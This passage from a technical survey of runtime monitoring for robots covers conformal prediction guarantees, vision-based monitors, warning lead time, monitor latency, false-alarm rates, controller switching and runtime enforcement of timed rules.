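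For the indirect method, they replaced the separate error level for each step with a single score for each run. They divide each position error by the largest error at that step in other runs, and the largest ratio is the run's score. Over the 13 steps of this forecast, the older version would have tolerated only a difference of less than 0.2/13, about 0.015, so it would have had no finite bound here.

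The main difficulty is knowing ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs in each of the two conditions, which is enough to check the mathematics, but an engineer with 800 runs from the real floor could calibrate on those directly. Without such data, ε is a guess. They suggest treating it as a tuning parameter, which is a reasonable way to make a monitor more cautious, but the 80% is then no longer guaranteed.

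### Several distinct futures

A single forecast works badly when clearly different futures are possible. Suppose a car at a junction can turn left, go straight on, or break a rule by turning right into a one-way street. An interval that contains 90% of the possible robustness values must then stretch from clearly negative to clearly positive, which gives a controller no useful information.

Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, produce a separate interval for each type of future, or *mode*. Their monitor, GenQPM, works in four steps:

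1. A diffusion model, the kind of neural network that many image generators use, generates a large number of possible trajectories from the current state.
2. A classifier sorts them into modes such as "left", "straight on" and "right".
3. For each mode, the program computes the robustness of its trajectories and takes the range between the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.
4. It widens or narrows this range by an amount that it has determined from calibration runs of the same mode.

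Calibrating each mode separately also removes part of the averaging problem, since good forecasts for a common mode can no longer make up for bad ones for a rare mode. Cairoli and colleagues compared the total width of the separate intervals with the width of a single interval, at a target of 90% coverage. All the data came from simulations:

| Task | Width of the single interval | Total width of the separate intervals | Coverage in each mode (%) |
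|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that settles at one of three levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 90.5, 90.4, 89.9 |
| Junction, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 99.7, 95.3, 96.0 |
| Junction, keep away from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 93.9, 86.6, 89.4 |
| Junction, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 97.3, 92.6, 95.6 |
| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2, 90.1, 90.3, 88.0 |

The separate intervals are about half as wide when the modes lead to different outcomes. In the third row, all the modes were safe, so there was little to gain from separating them. In the room with obstacles, the agent rarely took two of the four routes, and some intervals were infinite because there was too little data on those routes. According to the paper's text, coverage always met the target, but its table lists several modes at 86% to 89%. These shortfalls are small, but the method is meant to guarantee coverage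 in every mode.

How a robot can use the intervals depends on who chooses the mode. If the robot is about to turn, it can pick a direction whose whole interval is positive. If a pedestrian is deciding whether to step into the road, the intervals show that one mode is dangerous, but not how likely it is. The robot then still needs probabilities, or it has to prepare for the worst mode.

When a new car or pedestrian appears, the rule and the distribution of its robustness both change. GenQPM then simulates the new agent with a separate generative model and recomputes the calibration scores. The adjusted guarantee depends on the simulated behaviour being realistic.

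### Reading the present from images

All the forecasts above start from known positions and speeds. A robot with a camera first has to estimate these from images, and any error in the estimates carries over into every forecast. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to this step. Its monitors check rules about the present and the recent past, such as "the space in front has been clear for the last 16 steps". They don't forecast, but they could in principle give early warnings by checking whether the robot currently has enough distance to stop.

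The monitors should also work for rules that an operator writes after training. Hoxha and colleagues compare two designs, each with a neural network that reads a few recent images:

- The *rolling* monitor estimates seven quantities at each step, among them the clearance to the nearest pedestrian and the margin to a speed limit. It stores the estimates and evaluates the rule on the stored values.
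- The *semantic-basis* monitor directly estimates the results of 70 small rules. These are "always" and "eventually" for each of the seven quantities over each of five time windows. It then combines the results with "and" and "or" as the operator's rule requires.

The rolling monitor can check any rule about past values of the seven quantities within its memory, while the semantic-basis monitor can check only combinations of its 70 building blocks. But the rolling monitor's bound has to cover the largest error in the window, so it grows with the window's length. The semantic-basis monitor avoids this growth by estimating the result for the whole window at once.

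Hoxha and colleagues tested both monitors in a simulated crossing with a robot and three pedestrians, using overhead images of 64 by 64 pixels, 1,000 calibration runs and an error level of 10%. For the rule "the front has been clear", the rolling monitor had a smaller bound than the semantic-basis monitor over a 1-step window (0.21 against 0.33) but a larger one over 16 steps (2.25 against 0.56). The rule almost always held, and the rolling monitor could confirm this in 60% of cases, compared with 87% for the semantic-basis monitor.

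These figures apply to one random moment in each run. When the guarantee had to cover every moment of a run at once, the bounds for the same rule rose to 6.67 and 5.61, and both monitors could confirm the rule in only about 36% of cases. A robot that stops whenever its monitor can't confirm safety would spend most of its time standing still.

The second test used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Again, the monitors received no camera images; Hoxha and colleagues instead drew overhead views from the recorded movements. The results show that a coverage guarantee gives little information about how a monitor performs when a safety condition is violated. One condition, checked over a window of 4 steps, held 96% of the time. The semantic-basis monitor confirmed it in 85% of all cases and met its target of 90% coverage, yet it also declared the situation safe in 32% of the cases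 in which the condition was violated. Because violations were rare, these mistakes made up little more than 1% of all cases. The rolling monitor, with its larger bound, declared 10% of the unsafe cases safe and confirmed safety in 72% of all cases. For a condition that held only 62% of the time, the semantic-basis monitor declared 7% of unsafe cases safe and the rolling monitor 1%, but they could confirm safety in only 33% and 16% of cases, respectively.

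### Rules written as pictures

Some conditions are hard to express with distances and speeds. "The gripper is holding the cup" would normally need a special detector, and "the gripper has dropped the cup" might need another. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses *embeddings* instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, and a well-trained network produces similar lists for similar scenes. The engineer supplies reference images of the condition, and the monitor treats the condition as true when the embedding of the current camera image is close enough to that of a reference image. The temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until" then combine such conditions into rules.

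In one of their examples, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the rule is that the object must stay ungrasped. Over four frames, the distance to the nearest reference image rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. With a threshold of 0.409, the monitor reports a violation at the fourth frame, in which the gripper has grasped the object. Like the monitors of Hoxha and colleagues, this one checks what has already happened.

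The monitor's accuracy depends on the threshold, and Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to set it from labelled runs. The first picks the threshold that best balances false detections against missed ones. The second uses conformal prediction. It takes the largest distance at which the condition was actually true in each calibration run, and selects one of these distances with the same formula as before. With the chosen probability, the monitor then recognises the condition whenever it is present in a new run.

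They tested both on a simulated vehicle that drives towards different corners of a room. For the rule about reaching a goal, the conformal threshold raised the share of true cases that the monitor recognised from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. Kapoor and colleagues present the wider threshold as the safer choice, which holds for things the robot must avoid, such as a forbidden area, because the monitor recognises them sooner. For a condition that must remain true, such as "the gripper is holding the cup", a wider threshold is less safe because the monitor may go on accepting the condition after the cup has slipped.

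The paper reports its other results as F1 scores, which combine the two shares above into one number between 0 and 1. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the method averaged 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two other embedding-based monitors. The method scored 0.961 on moving an object past a wall but only 0.593 on sorting blocks, where both other monitors also did poorly.

On recordings of real robot arms from the DROID dataset, the monitor scored 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small 2024 model that answers questions about images. The result is weak evidence of how it would compare with current models. The test covered only five episodes, and the monitor identified the correct order of the phases in four of them. In the fifth, different phases of the task had nearly the same embeddings, so no threshold could reliably separate them.

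## Whether a warning leaves the robot time to act

In the braking example, the predictive monitor reports at 12.6 s that the robot will miss its deadline at 12.8 s. The report is correct, but 0.2 s is too little time to prevent the miss, even with full braking.

The monitor reports "violated" only if every continuation that its model allows breaks the rule. If the model covers everything the robot can do, the verdict always comes after the robot's last chance to obey. The verdict may still help someone outside the model, such as an operator who can send a second rover or a person who can step out of the way. For the robot itself to prevent a violation, the monitor has to warn while the violation is still avoidable, and some of those warnings will be about violations that would not have happened even without the warning.

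### The time a warning has to cover

Lead time is best counted from the moment of the measurement that triggers the warning, because that is the timestamp in the log. Several things have to happen before the robot is safe. The sensor delivers the measurement, messages travel between programs, the monitor computes its answer, and the robot carries out a manoeuvre. The warning is early enough if

lead time > sensing time + communication time + computation time + manoeuvre time.

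Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². The table splits the 0.3 s reaction time from the earlier stopping-distance example into invented but plausible parts, then adds 0.7 s of computation, which is roughly what Predictive Varanus needed per event for a model with 200 states.

| Stage | Time (s) | Distance (m) | Time with slow monitor (s) | Distance with slow monitor (m) |
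|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor delivers the measurement | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Messages travel | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Monitor computes | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Brakes engage | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Robot slows to a stop | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.30 | 1.6 | 2.00 | 3.0 |

The slower monitor adds 1.4 m to the distance the robot needs to stop. In a corridor where people step out of doorways, the robot may never have 3 m of free space ahead of it.

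For a collision, the condition is somewhat stricter than necessary. A robot that kept driving at 2 m/s would hit a wall 1.6 m away after 0.8 s, so a lead time of just over 0.8 s is enough, even though stopping takes 1.3 s. This is because a braking robot covers only half the distance it would at full speed in the same time.

For a rule about speed, the full braking time counts. The delays in the table total 0.3 s, so a robot that reacts only once a person is within 2 m has 0.2 s left to brake before its 0.5 s deadline, enough to slow by 0.4 m/s. Therefore, either the robot must drive slower than 0.7 m/s wherever a person might appear, or the monitor must forecast the person's approach.

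### The slowest response counts

An average response time doesn't show whether a monitor meets this condition. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 updates take 4.3 ms and the remaining one takes 700 ms. The average is only 5 ms, but at ten updates a second, a slow one occurs every 100 s, and the robot drives 1.4 m while it waits for the answer. The calculation must therefore use the longest possible response time.

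A monitor may also update most slowly when a violation is most likely, because a crowded hall produces more events and more possible continuations than an empty one.

In *ROSMonitoring*, Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues measured how much delay their framework, which Paltrinieri and Ferrando later extended, adds at increasing message rates. They connected ten programs, each publishing messages on its own channel and receiving those of the other nine. The monitors checked a rule that always held and took constant time, so the results mainly show the delay from intercepting messages. At 100 messages per second on each channel, the added delay was under 1 ms. At 500, a single monitor increased the time the exchange took by about 270%, while ten monitors, one per channel, increased it by about 9%. Delays at this rate could reach a few seconds but stayed below five. At 1,000, even ten monitors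 couldn't keep up.

If a warning arrives five seconds late, a robot moving at 2 m/s has already travelled 10 m. The bottleneck was the connection to the checking program, which handles messages one at a time to keep them in order. Splitting the work among several monitors shortens the queue but no longer keeps all messages in a single order, so it suits rules about one channel better than rules that relate two channels.

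If the monitor filters commands, the queue delays them too. In a simulation of NASA's Mars rover Curiosity, Ferrando and colleagues used a monitor to discard commands that would make the rover turn fast enough to roll over. A stop command would wait in the same queue, so it should bypass the monitor.

Restricting what a monitor may compute is one way to limit the response time. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, generate such monitors from requirements written in restricted English. An engineer enters a requirement in FRET, a NASA tool that translates it into temporal logic. Another tool, Ogma, turns the formula into a specification in the monitoring language Copilot. Copilot's compiler then produces C code that always finishes in a predictable time, and Ogma adds a ROS 2 program that supplies the data. In their example, if a motor on a four-rotor aircraft draws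 too much current for 10 s in strong wind, the current must drop to the limit within another 10 s.

Perez and colleagues give no measured response times, and knowing how long one run of the code takes doesn't put a limit on the delay of the whole chain. The ROS 2 program re-runs all its monitors whenever any input arrives, so the load grows with the number of requirements and the number of messages. This could also distort deadlines, because FRET counts durations in steps. If current and wind speed each arrive once a second and every message triggers a step, ten steps take only five seconds. Running the monitors on a fixed clock, which Perez and colleagues list as future work, would avoid this distortion.

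The monitors detect and report violations but don't respond to them. A monitor sends an empty message when it detects a violation and otherwise sends nothing, so the rest of the robot can't distinguish a crashed monitor from a satisfied rule. If a robot depends on its monitor for safety, the monitor should send a regular "all clear" signal, and the robot should brake when the signal is late. A slow response then causes a false alarm, which is usually better than a late warning.

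### Messages from several computers

Many robots contain several computers, each with its own clock, and the monitor has to combine their messages. *Distributed monitoring of timed properties*, by Henry, Jéron and colleagues, shows what the monitor can safely conclude. It assumes that every clock is within ε of the true time, and that messages from each computer arrive in order and are never lost, but may take any length of time.

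The monitor finds the earliest of the timestamps on the latest message from each computer and subtracts ε. It is certain to have every event up to the resulting time, so it bases its verdict on the run up to that point. Suppose ε is 0.05 s, and the latest messages carry the times 12.8 s (camera), 12.7 s (motor controller) and 12.2 s (arm). The verdict then covers the run only up to 12.15 s, even though the camera and motor data are much newer. The arm's computer may have sent no newer message because there was no event to report. Henry and colleagues suggest that computers send empty messages during long silences, but the time between these messages still adds to the delay of a warning.

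The order of events can also be unclear. Grosen and colleagues' method for uncertain timestamps assumes a known order, but here two events from different computers could have happened in either order if their timestamps differ by no more than 2ε. Suppose the robot mustn't drive until it has folded its arm, and the arm reports "folded" at 5.00 s while the wheels report "moving" at 5.08 s. One order satisfies the rule and the other violates it, so the verdict is "inconclusive", and no later message can change it.

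Henry and colleagues prove that their monitor never gives a wrong verdict and eventually detects every violation that would remain a violation if each timestamp shifted by up to 2ε. Detection can take arbitrarily long because message delays have no upper bound. A robot that has to brake in time needs a network with a guaranteed maximum delay, which the engineer can include in the lead-time calculation. Henry and colleagues had not yet implemented the algorithm, so its computation time is unknown.

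### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a monitor makes one forecast for every second of driving, and the robot would break its rule in 10 of 10,000 seconds. The monitor warns of 95% of these violations, but it also warns in 5% of the seconds without a violation. On average, it gives 9.5 correct warnings and 0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5 false ones. The robot therefore receives a warning about every 20 s, and only about 2% of the warnings are correct.

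A better detection rate hardly helps, since even a monitor that catches all ten violations would be right in only 2% of its warnings. The false-alarm rate makes the difference:

| False-alarm rate | False warnings | Correct warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499.5 | 9.5 | 2% |
| 1% | 99.9 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 9.5 | 90% |

The robot could also wait for two warnings in a row before acting. If the errors of successive forecasts were independent, the false-alarm rate would drop to 0.25% and the detection rate to 90%, so about 27% of the confirmed warnings would be correct. But the errors are rarely independent, because whatever caused the first one is usually still present a second later. Waiting for the second warning also uses a second of lead time, or 2 m of driving.

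For some tasks, delaying a warning is a good trade. In *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues describe a monitor that forecasts whether a patrolling drone will miss its next target. It reports a miss only after predicting one for several time steps. Meanwhile, the drone's controller can try to correct the error by changing speed.

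### What needless stops cost

With 53 false warnings for every correct one, and assuming that stopping prevents the violation, stopping at every warning is worthwhile if a violation is worse than 53 needless stops. A collision with a person is clearly worse than that, but a late delivery probably isn't.

Braking from 2 m/s and accelerating again at the same rate takes 1 s longer than driving on, and a 3 s pause raises the delay to 4 s. With 500 such stops in every 10,000 s of driving, the robot loses 2,000 s. An operator who finds that 49 of 50 warnings were false is also likely to switch the monitor off.

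Some needless stops are dangerous. Hard braking can topple a tall load or cause the vehicle behind to hit the robot, and a robot that stops in a doorway may block an escape route. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in midair. An engineer therefore has to check whether stopping is safe at every point where a false alarm could occur.

A milder response is often better while the danger is uncertain. If the robot slows from 2 m/s to 1 m/s, its stopping distance falls from 1.6 m to 0.55 m. It can then drive on while the monitor collects more measurements, and stop later if the danger turns out to be real.

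### After the robot has braked

If the robot in the example stops at every warning, its log contains 509 warnings and almost no violations. An analyst who counts a warning as right only when a violation follows would call all of them false, while one who counts every warning as a prevented violation would conclude that the monitor prevented 509 violations. The few violations that remain are those the monitor missed or reported too late, so its detection rate would also appear close to zero.

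When the robot acts on warnings, it also changes the situations the monitor has to forecast. Lindemann and colleagues' conformal guarantee covers runs like those used for calibration, so it no longer applies if the robot didn't respond to warnings in those runs but does now. The robot now spends more time standing among people, who may learn that they can walk in front of it. New calibration runs in which the robot responds to warnings would correct for this, but they lead to a new error bound, which changes when the robot brakes and so changes the runs again. At some point the engineer has to stop updating the bound and test it on further runs.

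Retraining the predictor on the new logs is riskier. In these logs, driving fast towards a person almost never ends in contact, because the robot braked each time. A predictor trained on them without information about the braking will rate such situations as harmless and stop warning. The logs need to record every intervention, and the predictor has to forecast what would happen without one.

Engineers have three main ways to find out whether warnings are right:

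| Method | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of logs from runs in which nothing acted on warnings | Whether each warning was right, and how early it came | It can't show how people would have responded to braking |
| Simulation of each situation with and without braking | Whether braking was necessary and whether it was enough | The result depends on how realistic the simulated people and sensors are |
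| Silent running, in which a real robot's monitor only records its warnings | Correctness and response times under real conditions | The robot does nothing to avoid the violations that the monitor predicts |

Replaying a log can hide delays, because the replay program can wait for the monitor to finish before it sends the next event. To measure lead time accurately, the engineer has to play the log at its original speed on the robot's own computer.

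Running the monitor without letting the robot act on its warnings is acceptable only if something else protects people, such as an operator with a stop button. If the operator presses the button, the analyst can't tell whether the predicted violation would have happened, and should count the case as unresolved, like a deadline that is still running when a log ends.

Violations are also rare in replay and silent running, which makes a monitor's detection rate hard to estimate. Suppose a monitor warns of all ten violations in a log. A monitor that detects only 74% of violations would still warn of all ten in about one in twenty such logs, so the result doesn't establish a detection rate of 95%. A simulator is better for estimating missed violations because it can produce thousands of dangerous situations. Real logs contain plenty of ordinary driving, so they are better for estimating false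 alarms.

### Switching to a simpler controller

One common response to a warning is to hand control to a second, simpler controller. The main controller may be a neural network that nobody can verify. The simpler one might only brake in a straight line, so engineers can prove which states it can safely take over from. The monitor has to switch controllers while the robot is still in one of those states. SOTER, a robot programming framework, uses this arrangement.

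The handover has to come early because the main controller might do anything until then. Suppose the monitor checks the robot every 0.1 s, and the brakes engage 0.3 s after a check that triggers them. After a check that finds the robot safe, the main controller may then keep control for another 0.4 s. In the worst case, it accelerates at 2 m/s², from 2 to 2.8 m/s, and the robot covers 0.96 m. The robot then needs 1.96 m to stop, so the monitor can leave the main controller in control only if more than 2.92 m ahead is free. A separate device that limits the speed to 2 m/s would reduce this distance to 1.8 m.

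The main controller should regain control only at a clearly larger distance than the one at which it handed over. If both switches happened at the same distance, the robot could alternate between braking and accelerating.

Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017), in *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, use falling robustness as the warning. They first test a drone's decision-making software with a model checker, assuming that a drone flying to a given point arrives within a certain time and stays inside a tube around the straight line to that point. They estimated the time and the width of the tube from more than 1,000 trajectories. The limits are tight, and two of 50 test flights broke them, so an STL monitor checks them during flight. When the robustness declines, the software can act before the drone leaves the tube.

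However, the time that a margin in metres gives the drone depends on how fast it drifts towards the edge of the tube. A margin of 0.2 m lasts 2 s at 0.1 m/s but only 0.1 s at 2 m/s. The experiments, all run in simulation, show where the robustness fell but not whether a response would have come in time.

### Holding back, delaying and inserting commands

An *enforcer* leaves the controller in charge but changes individual commands before they reach the motors. *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2014) allows it only to delay events. Suppose a server requires at least 5 time units between requests, and requests arrive at times 4 and 5. The enforcer passes on the first immediately and holds the second until time 9.

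Delays are less suitable for a robot, because its brake command has to take effect at once. This method also fails for some rules, because the enforcer may have to wait for a later event to find out whether a sequence is acceptable, and by then the first event may have missed its deadline. The theory assumes that the enforcer computes in zero time and that messages travel without delay. Pinisetty and colleagues point out that without this assumption, a monitor's computing time can change whether the system meets a timed rule. For example, an enforcer that takes 0.1 s to approve a brake command can make the robot miss its deadline for stopping.

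A model of the sender lets the enforcer release some events sooner. For example, a rule might require every series of arm movements to end with the command "fold". An enforcer without a model holds back every movement until "fold" arrives, because it can't undo a released movement. If the robot's program waits for each movement to finish before sending the next command, "fold" never arrives and the robot is stuck.

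In *Predictive Runtime Enforcement*, Pinisetty and colleagues avoid this by requiring the enforcer to release events immediately if they already satisfy the rule, or if every continuation the model allows will eventually satisfy it. If the model guarantees that the program always finishes with "fold", the enforcer releases each movement without delay. They checked their results with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. But the guarantee covers only senders that follow the model. If the robot's program crashes halfway, the enforcer has already released the movements that extend the arm.

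Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) add continuous movement in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*. They write the rule as a hybrid automaton, the type of model that Waga and colleagues use for gaps in logs. Their enforcer receives a command every second and can suppress or delay it. It can also insert its own command at any time between those it receives.

In their example, a car must stay more than 10 m behind the car in front, which drives at a constant 50 km/h. The following car starts 95 m behind at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and its faulty controller accelerates too much. Without the enforcer, the distance eventually falls below 10 m. With it, the run develops like this:

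| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Controller's command | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98.9 | accelerate | holds the command back |
| 1.29 | 100.0 | none | releases "accelerate" |
| 5.22 | 100.0 | none | inserts "keep speed" |
| 9.0 | 79.2 | accelerate | suppresses the command |
| 10.67 | 70.0 | none | inserts "slow down" |

After 15 s the cars are still 55.6 m apart. The enforcer intervenes so early because the automaton permits acceleration only when the gap is above 100 m and requires the car to slow down when it is below 70 m. The engineers set such limits in advance, using a curve that gives the safe speed for each distance. The enforcer acts only when the car reaches a limit, so the limits must leave room for braking.

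The formal condition for an enforceable rule doesn't ensure that a warning leaves the robot time to act. It requires that the robot always has some action that leads to a permitted state, and it counts "carry on" as an action. A car 10.1 m behind another and closing at 15 m/s satisfies this condition at that moment, but it cannot brake hard enough to stay more than 10 m away.

Sarwar and colleagues measured an average response time of 4.67 ms per event and concluded that the enforcer is fast enough for real-time use. The average comes from a single simulated run of 15 s, and they did not report a maximum response time. They leave tests on physical hardware to future work.

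### Would a stricter rule do the same job?

If engineers can calculate safe distances in advance, a robot may not need a predictive monitor. For a robot driving towards a wall, the stopping-distance rule gives the same warning as a forecast. A monitor that uses this rule does only a few arithmetic operations, so its longest response time is easy to determine, and a safety inspector can check the formula by hand.

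The objection applies beyond this example. A forecast from a fixed model depends only on the system's current state and what the monitor has stored about the run. Engineers could therefore compute in advance all the states in which the robot should receive a warning, and give the monitor a rule that describes them. Even Cimatti and colleagues' predictions for the sequence of ten events amount to a short list of time limits, such as "the seventh event must come by 525".

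For dangers a second or two away, the stricter rule is often the better choice. The robot has to keep 3.55 m away from everyone in front of it because a person might walk towards it at 1.5 m/s while it stops. A forecast that rules out such an approach would let the robot come 1.95 m closer. But if the forecast takes 0.7 s longer to compute, the person can turn around in the meantime, and the two can come 2.45 m closer to each other, which is more than the forecast saves. With a forecast that takes only 0.05 s longer, they would come about 0.18 m closer, so it could be worthwhile in a busy hall.

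A stricter rule works less well when the outcome depends on many remaining steps. Suppose a delivery robot uses 1% of its battery for every 20 m and must return to its dock when the charge falls to 30%, which is enough for 600 m. If its remaining stops and the trip back add up to 250 m, the rule makes it abandon deliveries it could have finished. If they add up to 700 m, the warning comes too late for the robot to finish its deliveries and return. The right limit depends on the route, and calculating it for each route is already a form of prediction.

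The patrolling drone of Gorostiaga and colleagues is a larger example of this. It must visit three places in order and avoid no-fly zones. A tailwind increases its speed over the ground and widens its turns, so whether it reaches the next place depends on the wind, the route and how its autopilot steers. A fixed wind limit would end some missions that the drone could complete and allow others that it couldn't.

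The monitor instead simulates the flight ahead in steps of 0.05 s, using a simplified model of the aircraft and the autopilot's steering algorithm. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating quantities from noisy measurements, keeps adjusting one of the model's parameters during the flight. The result determines what the drone does next:

- If it will reach the target area but pass far from the centre, it tries again immediately.
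- If it will miss the area completely, it skips this place and flies to the next.
- If it will drift too far from its intended position, it abandons the mission and lands.

Gorostiaga and colleagues tested this in simulation, with wind that grew steadily stronger. On the second flight from the first place to the second, the predicted error rose above 100 m, and the drone calculated new routes until one led to the target. After its second visit to the third place, the wind was too strong and the drone returned to its launch point. In real flights with a small quadcopter, they only recorded data and checked it afterwards for entry into no-fly zones. This check used a constant 13.4 MB of memory. For the predictive monitor, they report nearly constant memory use but no response times.

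Response time matters less here than in the corridor. The forecasts cover up to 200 s of flight, so an extra 0.7 s of computation would usually leave enough time to choose another route. But if an obstacle appears directly ahead, the drone may have only a second or two to turn, so it still needs a simple distance rule that doesn't wait for the forecast.
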